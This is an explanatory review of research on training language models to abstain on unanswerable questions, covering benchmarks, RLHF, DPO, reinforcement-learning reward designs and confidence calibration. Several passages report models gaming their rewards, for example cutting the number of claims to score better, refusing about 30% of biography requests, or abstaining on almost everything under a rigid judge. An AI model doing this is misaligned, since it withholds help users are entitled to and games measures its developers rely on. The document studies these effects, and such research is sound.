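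Lin, Gao and colleagues, however, observed that the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning does not make models more accurate and often leads them to state more false facts. They attribute this partly to supervised fine-tuning on information that is new to the model, a problem Kang's team also found in the experiments on unfamiliar examples.

These two findings are compatible, because Lin and colleagues evaluated the whole training sequence, including supervised fine-tuning, whereas Li's team applied RLHF to Alpaca and Vicuna, which had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Together with InstructGPT, these studies suggest that RLHF mostly reduced false statements relative to the supervised model on questions answered from memory, but increased them on tasks with a supplied text. This is roughly what one would expect from Schulman and Goldberg's argument.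 But the evidence for supplied texts comes from one family of models, trained on feedback from labellers who put helpfulness first.

### How AbstentionBench measures abstention

AbstentionBench tests models directly on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed a shortlist of 82 existing datasets and kept those in which abstaining was the right response to at least some questions. They also made three new datasets from well-known mathematics and science tests by selecting problems that give some information before the question, then deleting everything except the question. Each shortened problem appears alongside the original to test whether a model abstains on the shortened version and still solves the original.

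The benchmark's questions fall into six scenarios. "Underspecified context" covers context-unanswerable questions, which include SQuAD 2.0, questions about scientific papers and the medical questions with the patient's history removed. Two more scenarios cover false premises and questions with no known answer. The other three are subjective questions, underspecified intent (the question itself is unclear, for example about which country it refers to), and "stale" questions, whose answers may have changed since the model's training data ended. Stale questions are the closest to beyond-knowledge questions, which the benchmark otherwise leaves out.

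The judge that classifies responses is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model. To check it, the researchers labelled 300 responses from two models, used half to refine the judge's instructions and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy was 88%, its precision was 86% (the share of responses it classified as abstentions that really were) and its recall was 83% (the share of abstentions it identified). GPT-4o was slightly more accurate, at 89%, but its recall was only 77%.

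The judge's instructions include the benchmark's own label for whether the model should abstain, with a warning that the label may be wrong. The label may have made the judge more likely to count an ambiguous response as an abstention when the label called for one. This would inflate every model's recall, but it would distort comparisons only if some models wrote more ambiguous responses than others.

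### Tülu 3, stage by stage

To find out what each training stage does, Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every stage. The starting point was a Llama 3.1 base model. Supervised fine-tuning came first, followed by DPO on preference pairs and then RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. The averages across all datasets were:

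| Stage | 8B: accuracy | 8B: abstention recall | 70B: accuracy | 70B: abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| After SFT | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| After DPO | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| After RLVR | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

DPO raised average recall by ten points at both model sizes and accuracy on the answerable questions by nine, so the models became better at abstaining without becoming less accurate. These results do not support the idea that preference training always discourages abstention. RLVR lowered recall by two points in the smaller model and one in the larger. The researchers call this a surprising degradation, but such a small change in an average is weak evidence by itself, given the judge's error rate.

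In most scenarios, recall rose through SFT and DPO, but on questions with an underspecified context it dropped sharply during SFT and ended below the base model's level. The larger models showed the same pattern. This decline is not visible in the averages, but it matters for anyone asking about a document. DPO was therefore not the main cause of the decline, and it helped mainly with other kinds of unanswerable question.

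Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few prompts with missing context. A model trained on thousands of examples where the supplied text contains the answer, and hardly any where it doesn't, learns to expect an answer in the text. InstructGPT's supervised stage greatly reduced invented content, which seems to contradict this explanation. However, its examples came from labellers who could read the supplied text and keep their responses to it, and the two studies used different measures.

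Some of the drop may also arise because base models often fail to answer at all. The 8B base model got only 42% of the answerable questions right, and the judge could easily have mistaken some of its evasive or rambling replies for abstentions. Training it to respond properly would then lower its apparent recall even if it had never recognised missing information.

Similar caution applies to the improvements. Tülu 3's training data includes the training portion of CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline to fulfil as asked, and AbstentionBench takes seven of its subsets from CoCoNot's test questions. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that this shared source complicates the comparison. It also means that Tülu 3 did not learn abstention from general preferences alone.

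A further comparison covered Llama 3.1 base models and Meta's own Instruct versions, which had gone through several rounds of SFT and DPO. At 70B, the results were broadly similar to Tülu 3's, and underspecified context and subjective questions remained difficult. At 8B, Meta's training generally improved recall. Meta's 8B Instruct model averaged 66%, against 51% for the finished Tülu 3 model built on the same base. At 70B, the Tülu 3 model was slightly ahead, at 66% to 64%. Two training recipes that both combine SFT and DPO can therefore produce quite different abstention rates from the same base model.

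### Who supplied Tülu 3's preferences?

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes how GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the responses in the preference data used to train the Tülu 3 models. The developers took prompts from several collections and obtained four responses to each from different models. GPT-4o rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the preferred one, and the developers picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. The final mixes contained 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model.

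The ten-point gain after DPO is therefore evidence about feedback from a model, and only weak evidence about what human raters would have taught. The rating scheme is a specific reason to expect a difference, because it averages four separate scores. Suppose a response that names the missing information gets 2 for helpfulness, 3 for following the instruction, and 5 each for honesty and truthfulness, for an average of 3.75. A fluent fabrication might get 5 for helpfulness, 5 for following the instruction, and 1 each for honesty and truthfulness, for a lower average of 3. A rater who gives only an overall impression, or puts helpfulness first as InstructGPT's labellers did, might well choose the fabrication.

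The scheme still depends on GPT-4o detecting the fabrication. Honesty and truthfulness make up half of the score, so if GPT-4o misses the error and gives each a 4 instead of a 1, the fabrication averages 4.5 and wins easily.

Tülu 3's developers also adjusted DPO for length, in a way that could matter for abstentions, which tend to be short. Their version minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

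where $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from and $|y|$ the number of tokens in a response. Standard DPO lacks the two divisions by length. Without them, a small change in the probability of each token adds up over a long response, so a 300-token answer can move the total far more than a 10-token "the passage doesn't say". Dividing by length compares the average change per token. *Tulu 3* gives the motive as countering the preference for longer responses that is common in both people and models. Nobody has shown from these data that the adjustment contributed to the rise in abstention, but it is one more way in which Tülu 3's DPO stage differs from the RLHF used for InstructGPT.

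The developers also tried adding preference pairs based on CoCoNot. The mix that included them averaged 61.2 on their development tests, compared with 62.3 for the best mix, and the final version left them out as a separate source. The mixes differed in other ways too, so the gap does not show how teaching abstention affected the average. But the developers were choosing data to maximise average performance across many skills, which gives a developer little reason to keep examples that help only with unanswerable questions.

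### Reasoning models

The decline after RLVR led Kirichenko and colleagues to test models trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They paired two of these with the ordinary instruction-tuned models from which they were built:

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 75% | 71% |
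| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |

Recall fell by 20 points in one pair and 28 in the other. The paper's headline figure of a 24% drop is the average of these, in percentage points. This drop is far larger than the change after Tülu 3's RLVR stage. Recall also fell on mathematics and science problems, where the reasoning models are strongest. When a problem lacked a key quantity, s1.1 often invented one and then solved the completed problem.

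Human preferences probably don't explain this, because the reasoning training came after the stages that use them. The DeepSeek model is a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek R1, so it learned the habit of answering by imitation, and this isn't a clean test of reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that the underlying reward favours definite, confident responses.

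To test whether longer reasoning helped, the researchers stopped s1.1's reasoning at points between 512 and 4,096 tokens and made it answer. With more reasoning, its accuracy improved, but its recall stayed about the same on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and fell on another. Changing the reasoning-effort setting on OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

The reasoning often contained expressions of doubt that were missing from the final answer. When the judge read the reasoning as well, it found more abstentions, although it also found more on questions that the model should have answered. Part of the problem therefore seems to be how the model turns its reasoning into a reply. The researchers also made s1.1 stop and respond by adding the words "Final Answer" after its reasoning, which may have encouraged it to give a definite answer.

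### Commercial models

Among the three commercial systems in AbstentionBench, GPT-4o had an average abstention recall of 69%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 67% and o1 66%. The open Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is presumably much smaller than any of them, also scored 66%, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 68%. Greater size and general ability brought almost no improvement in recall. Most models had high precision on most datasets, so they seldom abstained when they should have answered.

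These systems date from 2024, and their developers have since released much more capable ones, so the figures may not apply to current products. However, the Llama results give little reason to expect that greater capability alone would have solved the problem.

These results, and newer ones of the same kind, also cannot isolate the effect of human feedback. Kirichenko and colleagues tested only the finished versions of the commercial systems. GPT-4o and o1 differ by three points, but they may also differ in their original training data, supervised examples, preference data and reasoning training. A developer could settle the question by testing the same model immediately before and after the preference stage, on matched answerable and unanswerable questions, and counting abstentions separately from errors.

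The instructions given to a model can change the result. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's question) describing when to abstain, recall rose in both ordinary and reasoning models, with no significant loss of precision. A commercial assistant usually runs with its developer's system prompt, so it may abstain more or less often than the same model does in a benchmark.

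## Does rewarding abstention on unanswerable questions reduce fabrication?

The RLVR stage lowered Tülu 3's average abstention recall by only a point or two. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found much larger drops after training models with reinforcement learning on competition mathematics alone. They reversed most of the decline by changing a tenth of the training problems. Their reward used only an answer key and a label for each problem that had no answer, without human ratings or the model's confidence.

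### Adding unanswerable problems

The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini model to make some of the 40,307 competition math problems in the DeepScaleR dataset unanswerable. The model could delete a key fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, add a reference to something missing from the problem, or remove the question. It could also leave a problem unchanged if no edit would look plausible. The researchers called the result Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). Most of its problems are context-unanswerable.

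In one example, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The problem asks which number was erased, but it has been edited so that it no longer states the first integer. A model with standard training assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37. That fits the average, but so does erasing 21 from the 35 integers that start at 18. A model trained with SUM wrote that the problem gave neither the first integer nor how many there were, and answered "I don't know".

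Telling whether a competition problem is unanswerable takes some skill, so two of the researchers checked 300 random samples themselves. Their agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They judged 87% of o3-mini's edits correct, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. Roughly one in eight of the training problems labelled unanswerable was therefore mislabelled, but people verified all 246 test problems.

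The reward was 1 for correctly answering an answerable problem or abstaining on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. Standard training contained no unanswerable problems, so abstaining was never rewarded. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 8% of the problems from UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems labelled by people, down from 30% before. The other three models also became less likely to abstain.

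Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with SUM problems in place of 10% of the data. The table compares the two versions, with standard training first:

| Model | Abstention on UMWP | Abstention on SelfAware | Abstention on SUM test | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
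| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fabrication rate on UMWP fell from at most 92% to at most 15%. The true rates may be lower because the scoring accepted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in a marked answer box. A model that explained in its own words what was missing got no credit, so some of the improvement may come from learning the required phrase. Accuracy also fell by five points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by seven on AMC 2023, which has only 40 questions.

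The SelfAware result is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. Shi and colleagues conclude that models trained only on mathematics learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge in general. But they used only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, and all five of their answerable tests were mathematical or scientific problems. A model that replied "I don't know" to every ordinary factual question would score 100% on SelfAware and lose nothing on the other tests. Wagner also found that the wording of many SelfAware questions reveals whether they can be answered.

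A larger share of unanswerable problems also strengthens the incentive to abstain. Suppose a model can't tell whether a problem is answerable and would solve a share $p$ of similar answerable problems. If 10% of problems are unanswerable, abstaining earns 0.1 on average and answering earns $0.9p$, so abstaining earns more when $p$ is below 11%. With 30% unanswerable, that threshold rises to 43%. With 50%, abstaining earns at least as much as answering, however capable the model is.

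The results broadly fit this calculation. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on about 95% of unanswerable test questions, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from about 55% to 45%. Llama's accuracy fell from 36% to 25%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy stayed between 50% and 53% with every mix, perhaps because it was better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The small Math-1.5B model hardly learned to abstain when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, but its abstention rate reached about 90% when 30% were.

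### Does the prompt have to invite abstention?

Shi and colleagues added an instruction to every question to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained to abstain still does so without such an instruction.

Their short-answer training combined trivia questions from TriviaQA with mathematics problems, a quarter of them unanswerable problems from SUM. An answer that matched the key earned 1, abstaining earned 0.1 and a wrong answer earned 0, with a small penalty for a badly formatted reply. Under the decision rule for answering or abstaining, the model should answer a question from memory whenever its chance of being right exceeds 10%. Even this small reward greatly reduced wrong answers. The results for Qwen3-4B, compared with the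 same model before this training, were:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SUM, unanswerable problems: abstained | 5.5% | 74.2% |
| SelfAware, unanswerable questions: abstained | 53.9% | 96.5% |
| TriviaQA: right / wrong | 33.7% / 65.9% | 45.4% / 28.9% |
| SimpleQA: right / wrong | 2.7% / 70.6% | 1.8% / 13.0% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics: right | 50.0% | 47.5% |

TriviaQA and SimpleQA test questions beyond a model's knowledge. SimpleQA is so hard for a model of this size that abstaining is nearly always the best policy, and the trained model abstained about 85% of the time. On TriviaQA, it got more questions right and fewer wrong. The second model in the study, MiMo-7B, abstained on 84% of SUM problems after training, up from 41%, and became more accurate at mathematics.

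In the experiment on instructions, Wang and colleagues included the "I don't know" instruction in only half of the training prompts and removed it from every test prompt. Accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell to zero. They conclude that the model's ability to abstain depends on the instruction, and they recommend that developers include one in the system prompt.

This seriously weakens the claim that such training teaches a model to recognise unanswerable questions. If the model could recognise them, it should sometimes have objected without being told that it may. One likely reason it didn't is that it almost never abstained in training when the instruction was absent, so the algorithm had almost no abstentions to reward. Shi and colleagues' models were always given the instruction, so the 85% figure may not hold without it.

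### Three-valued rewards

The reward in the SUM experiments gives credit for abstaining only when a problem has been labelled unanswerable. Beyond-knowledge questions would need separate labels for each model, because models know different things. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids such labels by giving +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer on every question. Under this reward, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be correct.

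The training used GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the average for its group. The reward was +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions score above average and become more common. If it contains two correct answers, one abstention and one wrong answer, the average is 0.25, so the abstention scores below average and becomes less common. With a two-valued reward of +1 for correct and −1 for everything else, an abstention never scores above a wrong answer, and it becomes less common whenever the group contains a correct answer.

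The training questions came from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions that come with up to 50 web pages. The prompt allowed the model to say "I don't know", or "invalid question" if the question had a false premise. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compared each response with the answer key. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with retrieved documents, on CRAG and averaged over CRAG and three other question sets:

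| Training | CRAG: right / wrong / abstained | Average: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 49% / 44% / 8% | 38% / 54% / 8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 51% / 49% / 0% | 41% / 59% / 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" labels | 48% / 33% / 19% | 40% / 49% / 11% |
| RLHF | 53% / 40% / 8% | 43% / 50% / 8% |
| Reinforcement learning, two-valued reward | 60% / 40% / 0% | 52% / 48% / 0% |
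| Reinforcement learning, three-valued reward | 57% / 19% / 24% | 44% / 19% / 37% |

The two bottom rows are the most informative, because only the reward differs between them. The three-valued reward, which gives abstention its own value, halved the share of wrong answers on CRAG but lowered accuracy by about four points. Over all four tests, it lowered accuracy by eight points. Reinforcement learning with either reward raised accuracy above the untrained model's, but the RLHF version made nearly as many errors as the untrained one.

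These figures mix several kinds of question. Some questions are presumably context-unanswerable, meaning that the web pages lack the answer, although the answer key contains one. Abstaining on such a question earns 0 in training, and the results do not separate errors on these questions from other errors. The 19% is therefore an error rate over all questions, and the fabrication rate on context-unanswerable questions could be higher or lower.

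Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. Under the decision rule, rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 give confidence thresholds for answering of 25%, 50% and 75%. On CRAG, raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 percentage points and correct answers by 1.1. Raising it from 0 to +0.5 reduced wrong answers by another 3.6 points and correct answers by another 6.1. They recommend 0 because it gave the highest "truthfulness", which they define as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. But that measure is the average reward when abstaining is worth 0. If abstaining is worth +0.5 to a user, the version trained with that reward scores slightly higher.

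The reward also depends on a good judge. When a rule-based check replaced the 70B model as judge, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got none right. The rigid rules probably marked many correct answers wrong because of their wording, so abstaining earned more reward than answering.

### How finely can developers tune abstention?

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried more values on two smaller models. They kept +1 for correct and −1 for wrong, and varied the reward for choosing "I don't know" as a fifth option on medical entrance-exam questions. Every question had an answer in the key, so these too are beyond-knowledge questions. The threshold column below comes from the decision rule, and the other figures show the shares right, wrong and abstained:

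| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 45% / 49% / 7% | 65% / 27% / 7% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

For Granite, the abstention reward gives only coarse control over the trade-off between accuracy and errors, though Jha and colleagues describe it as a direct control. The model gets about 46% of these questions right, and its abstention rate jumps from 7% to 78% as the threshold moves from 37.5% to 50%. One would expect this if the model has about the same chance of being right on most questions, or can't tell which ones it is likely to get right.

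The Qwen results don't support the researchers' suggestion that a moderate reward for abstaining reduces errors without much loss of accuracy. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, training didn't change the share of wrong answers, but it turned about ten percentage points of correct answers into abstentions. With a reward of 0.3, wrong and correct answers both fell by 17 points. The test set held only about 100 questions, so differences of around five points could be due to chance.

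On open-ended mathematics, the untrained Granite model abstained on only 0.03% of problems, or about one reply in 3,300, even though the prompt told it to abstain unless certain. GRPO sampled replies in groups of eight per problem, so only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention. After training with a reward of −0.25, the model never abstained, but its errors still fell because it got 66% of the problems right, up from 46%.

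To give the algorithm some abstentions to reinforce, the researchers first used supervised fine-tuning on exam questions, with "I don't know" as the answer to a random 30%. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on the mathematics problems, with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining. It got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. Jha and colleagues point out that it made half as many errors as the original model. Teaching a model to abstain at random evidently solves the problem of rare abstentions, but it also loses many correct answers. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, the error rate was 8 percentage points lower and the share of correct answers was 31 points lower.

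### Avoiding errors by saying less

When a response contains many claims, a model can reduce its errors without abstaining. Wang and colleagues also trained their models to write long answers, some about a supplied document. A response received a reward of 1 if every claim was supported and 0 otherwise. It lost up to 0.2 for formatting errors and up to another 0.2 for containing little information. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, extracted and checked the claims.

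On Facts Grounding, which tests whether answers keep to a supplied document, MiMo-7B's share of fully supported responses rose from 35% to 79%, while its average response shrank from 14.2 claims to 5.4. The accuracy of those claims implies that unsupported claims fell from about 2.1 per response to 0.3, and that supported claims fell by more than half, from about 12.1 to 5.1.

The reward makes it sensible to make fewer claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a response with 14 claims has a 49% chance of earning the point, while one with five claims has a 77% chance. The expected gain of about 0.29 points is larger than the whole deduction for being uninformative.

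The researchers tried two stronger incentives to write more. The first rewarded responses that a language model judged more informative than the original model's, but this did not noticeably increase the number of claims. The second rewarded the number of claims directly, which produced longer responses but the lowest accuracy of any version on all three long-answer tests. These tests also counted a response with no claims as correct. Human evaluators found that the trained Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of requests on FactScore, a biography-writing test, so part of its improvement there came from refusing to answer.

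Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, tried to prevent this by rewarding useful content claim by claim. In their method, called RLFH, the model splits its own response into statements, checks each one against Wikipedia, and rates how informative it is. True statements increase the reward, false or unverifiable ones reduce it, and more informative statements have a larger effect in either direction.

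The experiments include 191 questions from SQuAD 2.0, but readers can learn almost nothing from them about unanswerable questions because the researchers did not report those results separately. They counted the true and false facts in each response, so a model that gave true but irrelevant facts in reply to an unanswerable question could score well. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the share of correct facts rose from 77.7% to 78.6%, compared with 78.3% for a supervised baseline. The share of questions the model responded to rose from 98% to nearly 100%.

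The share of Qwen2.5-7B's claims that were true rose from 81.3% to 83.0%. It made fewer false claims per response (3.6, down from 4.8) but also fewer true ones (17.3, down from 21.1). Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the trained models are generally more conservative, and warn that a model judging its own answers might approve its own mistakes.

### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

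An abstention can also be uninformative, so *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for abstaining on an unanswerable question and then for identifying the missing information. If a problem asks for $x^2 + y$ and never defines $y$, the model earns 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining that $y$ is undefined. A small language model checks the explanation against a reference.

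On answerable questions, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" earns −1. Training began with 4,600 supervised examples written by DeepSeek-V3 and drawn from parts of AbstentionBench that include reading comprehension, medicine and false premises. Reinforcement learning then used SUM, with about 30% unanswerable problems.

The extra reward lowers how sure the model must be that a problem is unanswerable before abstaining is worthwhile. If the model would certainly solve the problem were it answerable, but can't explain what is missing, it must be more than 87% sure. If it can explain this correctly, the threshold falls to 67%. The reward therefore favours abstaining when the model can point to a specific gap, which is what a person asking about a document needs.

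This reward scheme encourages fabrication on beyond-knowledge questions, which are answerable but which the model can't solve. It deducts a point for admitting ignorance and nothing for a wrong answer, so guessing is the better strategy. That seems reasonable for mathematics practice but unsuitable for an assistant that answers factual questions from memory.

Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in this way. They report that the trained model did substantially better than the original on three tests of abstention and still performed well on answerable questions. On unanswerable questions, the 3-billion-parameter model was competitive with much larger systems such as DeepSeek-R1. But their main test set comes largely from the same parts of AbstentionBench as the supervised examples, and the same procedure generated both. The larger systems had no such preparation, so the comparison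 is better evidence of the value of targeted training than of how well the small model would handle unfamiliar kinds of missing information.

### Is it the reinforcement learning or the examples?

Both versions in the SUM study used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and differed only in a tenth of their training data. Without the unanswerable problems, reinforcement learning reduced abstention, so it can't by itself explain the rise. The study didn't include a version trained on the same problems with supervised fine-tuning, which might have worked equally well.

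TruthRL shows that unanswerable examples aren't always necessary. Its answer key had an answer for nearly every question, and changing the reward was enough to halve the errors. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the same questions with a supervised method based on R-Tuning. They sampled 256 responses to each question from the model before this training and, if none was correct, replaced the true answer with "I don't know" in the training data.

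On CRAG with retrieved pages, the supervised model gave wrong answers 33% of the time, compared with 19% for the reinforcement learning model. It also transferred poorly to other tasks. On GSM8K, which is unlike anything in the training data, it abstained on 91% of problems and solved 2%, while the reinforcement learning model solved 85%. When Qwen2.5-7B had to answer from memory, the two methods had similar average error rates (11% and 13%), but the supervised model gave about half as many correct answers.

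The comparison favours reinforcement learning partly because of how the researchers labelled the questions. A question that the model gets right once in 256 attempts counts as known, so the supervised version learns to answer it. The three-valued reward encourages the model to abstain when its chance of being right is below 50%. A fairer baseline would train the model to say "I don't know" to every question it usually gets wrong. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) comes closer, training the model to add "I am unsure" after the reference answer to any question it originally got wrong. Papers that report beating "R-Tuning" may therefore have used quite different baselines.

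Wei and colleagues also tried DPO, using pairs that preferred "I don't know" to a wrong answer on the questions the model never got right. This left the error rate on CRAG at about 44%. Repeating the process with fresh responses reduced it to 30% in the third round, but it rose again in the fourth. Training on the model's current responses seems to help, probably because the questions it can answer change during training.

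In an experiment by Kang's team, however, imitation alone taught a model when to abstain. Jha and colleagues' mathematics results suggest that imitation makes abstention common enough to reward, and that reinforcement learning can then adjust how often the model abstains.

All of this supervised evidence concerns questions that have answers. None of these studies compares imitation with reinforcement learning on the same examples when the passage leaves out the requested fact. Goldberg expected imitation to do well on such passages. Researchers could test this directly with SUM by fine-tuning one copy of a model on worked solutions and written abstentions, and training another with the 0-or-1 reward on the same problems. They could then compare both on missing-context questions, with and without the instruction to say "I don't know".

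## How is a model's confidence measured, and what does human-feedback training do to it?

The decision rule for answering or abstaining depends on $p$, the chance that the model's best answer is right. None of the rewards described so far measures $p$. Under TruthRL's three-valued reward, for example, the model learns by trial and error which kinds of question are worth answering. A confidence score estimates $p$, and developers can use it to decide which answers to withhold, which training examples to relabel or how large a reward to give. Researchers get these scores from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, from repeated answers to the same question, or by asking the model how sure it is.

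### Three measures of confidence

The cheapest measure needs only one answer. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, take the average log-probability of the answer's tokens:

$$s(q) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(t_i \mid q, t_{<i})$$

where $q$ is the question and $t_1, \dots, t_m$ are the tokens of the answer. Suppose a model answers the whaling-treaty question with "Bald Eagle Protection Act", each word is one token, and their probabilities are 0.40, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95. The natural logarithms are −0.92, −0.11, −0.22 and −0.05, which average −0.32. Converted back to a probability, that is about 72% per token. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the four, only 27%.

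Averaging token log-probabilities keeps a long answer from scoring badly merely because it is long, but it also makes uncertainty about any one token count for less. In this example, most of the uncertainty is in the first token, where the model picks a law. After "Bald", the rest of the name is almost certain, which raises the average. SALU, a training method that combines confidence with human feedback, also uses token log-probabilities.

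Token probabilities depend on wording as well as on facts. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues point out that a model may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Each phrase then looks uncertain even if the model is confident that the answer is Washington.

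Repeated sampling avoids this problem. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sampled ten answers to each question, used a language model to group the ones that meant the same thing, and took the share of the most common answer as the confidence. If six of the ten agree, the confidence is 60%.

Semantic entropy summarises the whole spread of answers. A separate model sorts them into clusters, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If $p(c_j)$ is the probability of cluster $j$, the usual entropy formula is

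$$-\sum_j p(c_j)\log p(c_j)$$

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten answers that form clusters of six, three and one give 0.90. The formula printed in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) averages $-\log p(c_j)$ over the clusters without weighting them by probability. It gives a nine-to-one split a score of 1.20 and an even split only 0.69, so a single odd answer can make a consistent model look very uncertain.

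The third measure is confidence that the model states in words. Tian and colleagues asked models for one or more guesses with a probability for each. In a variant, the model chose a phrase from a list running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and the researchers converted it to a number using a survey of 123 people. Kadavath and colleagues used a method partway between stated confidence and token probability. They showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false, and measured the probability it gave to "(A)".

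### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

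where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Here is an example with 100 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.13. Studies differ in how they form the groups, and Tian and colleagues' definition allows squared gaps, so figures from different papers aren't strictly comparable.

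The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy matters most to a user when confidence is high. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time.

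A confidence score can have a low ECE and still be useless for abstention. If the model in the table had given every answer 63% confidence, its ECE would be zero, because 63% of its answers were right, but the score wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to withhold. AUROC measures how well a score ranks answers, here as the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. The Brier score, the average squared error of the confidence, reflects both calibration and ranking. A developer who can choose any cut-off mainly needs a good ranking, but an instruction such as "answer only if you are at least 75% sure" also requires calibration.

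### What happens to calibration after RLHF?

In 2023, OpenAI published calibration plots for GPT-4 before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the probabilities the model assigned to its answers closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but matched it much less closely afterward. OpenAI also reported that RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA, so the same round of training can make a model more truthful and less well calibrated.

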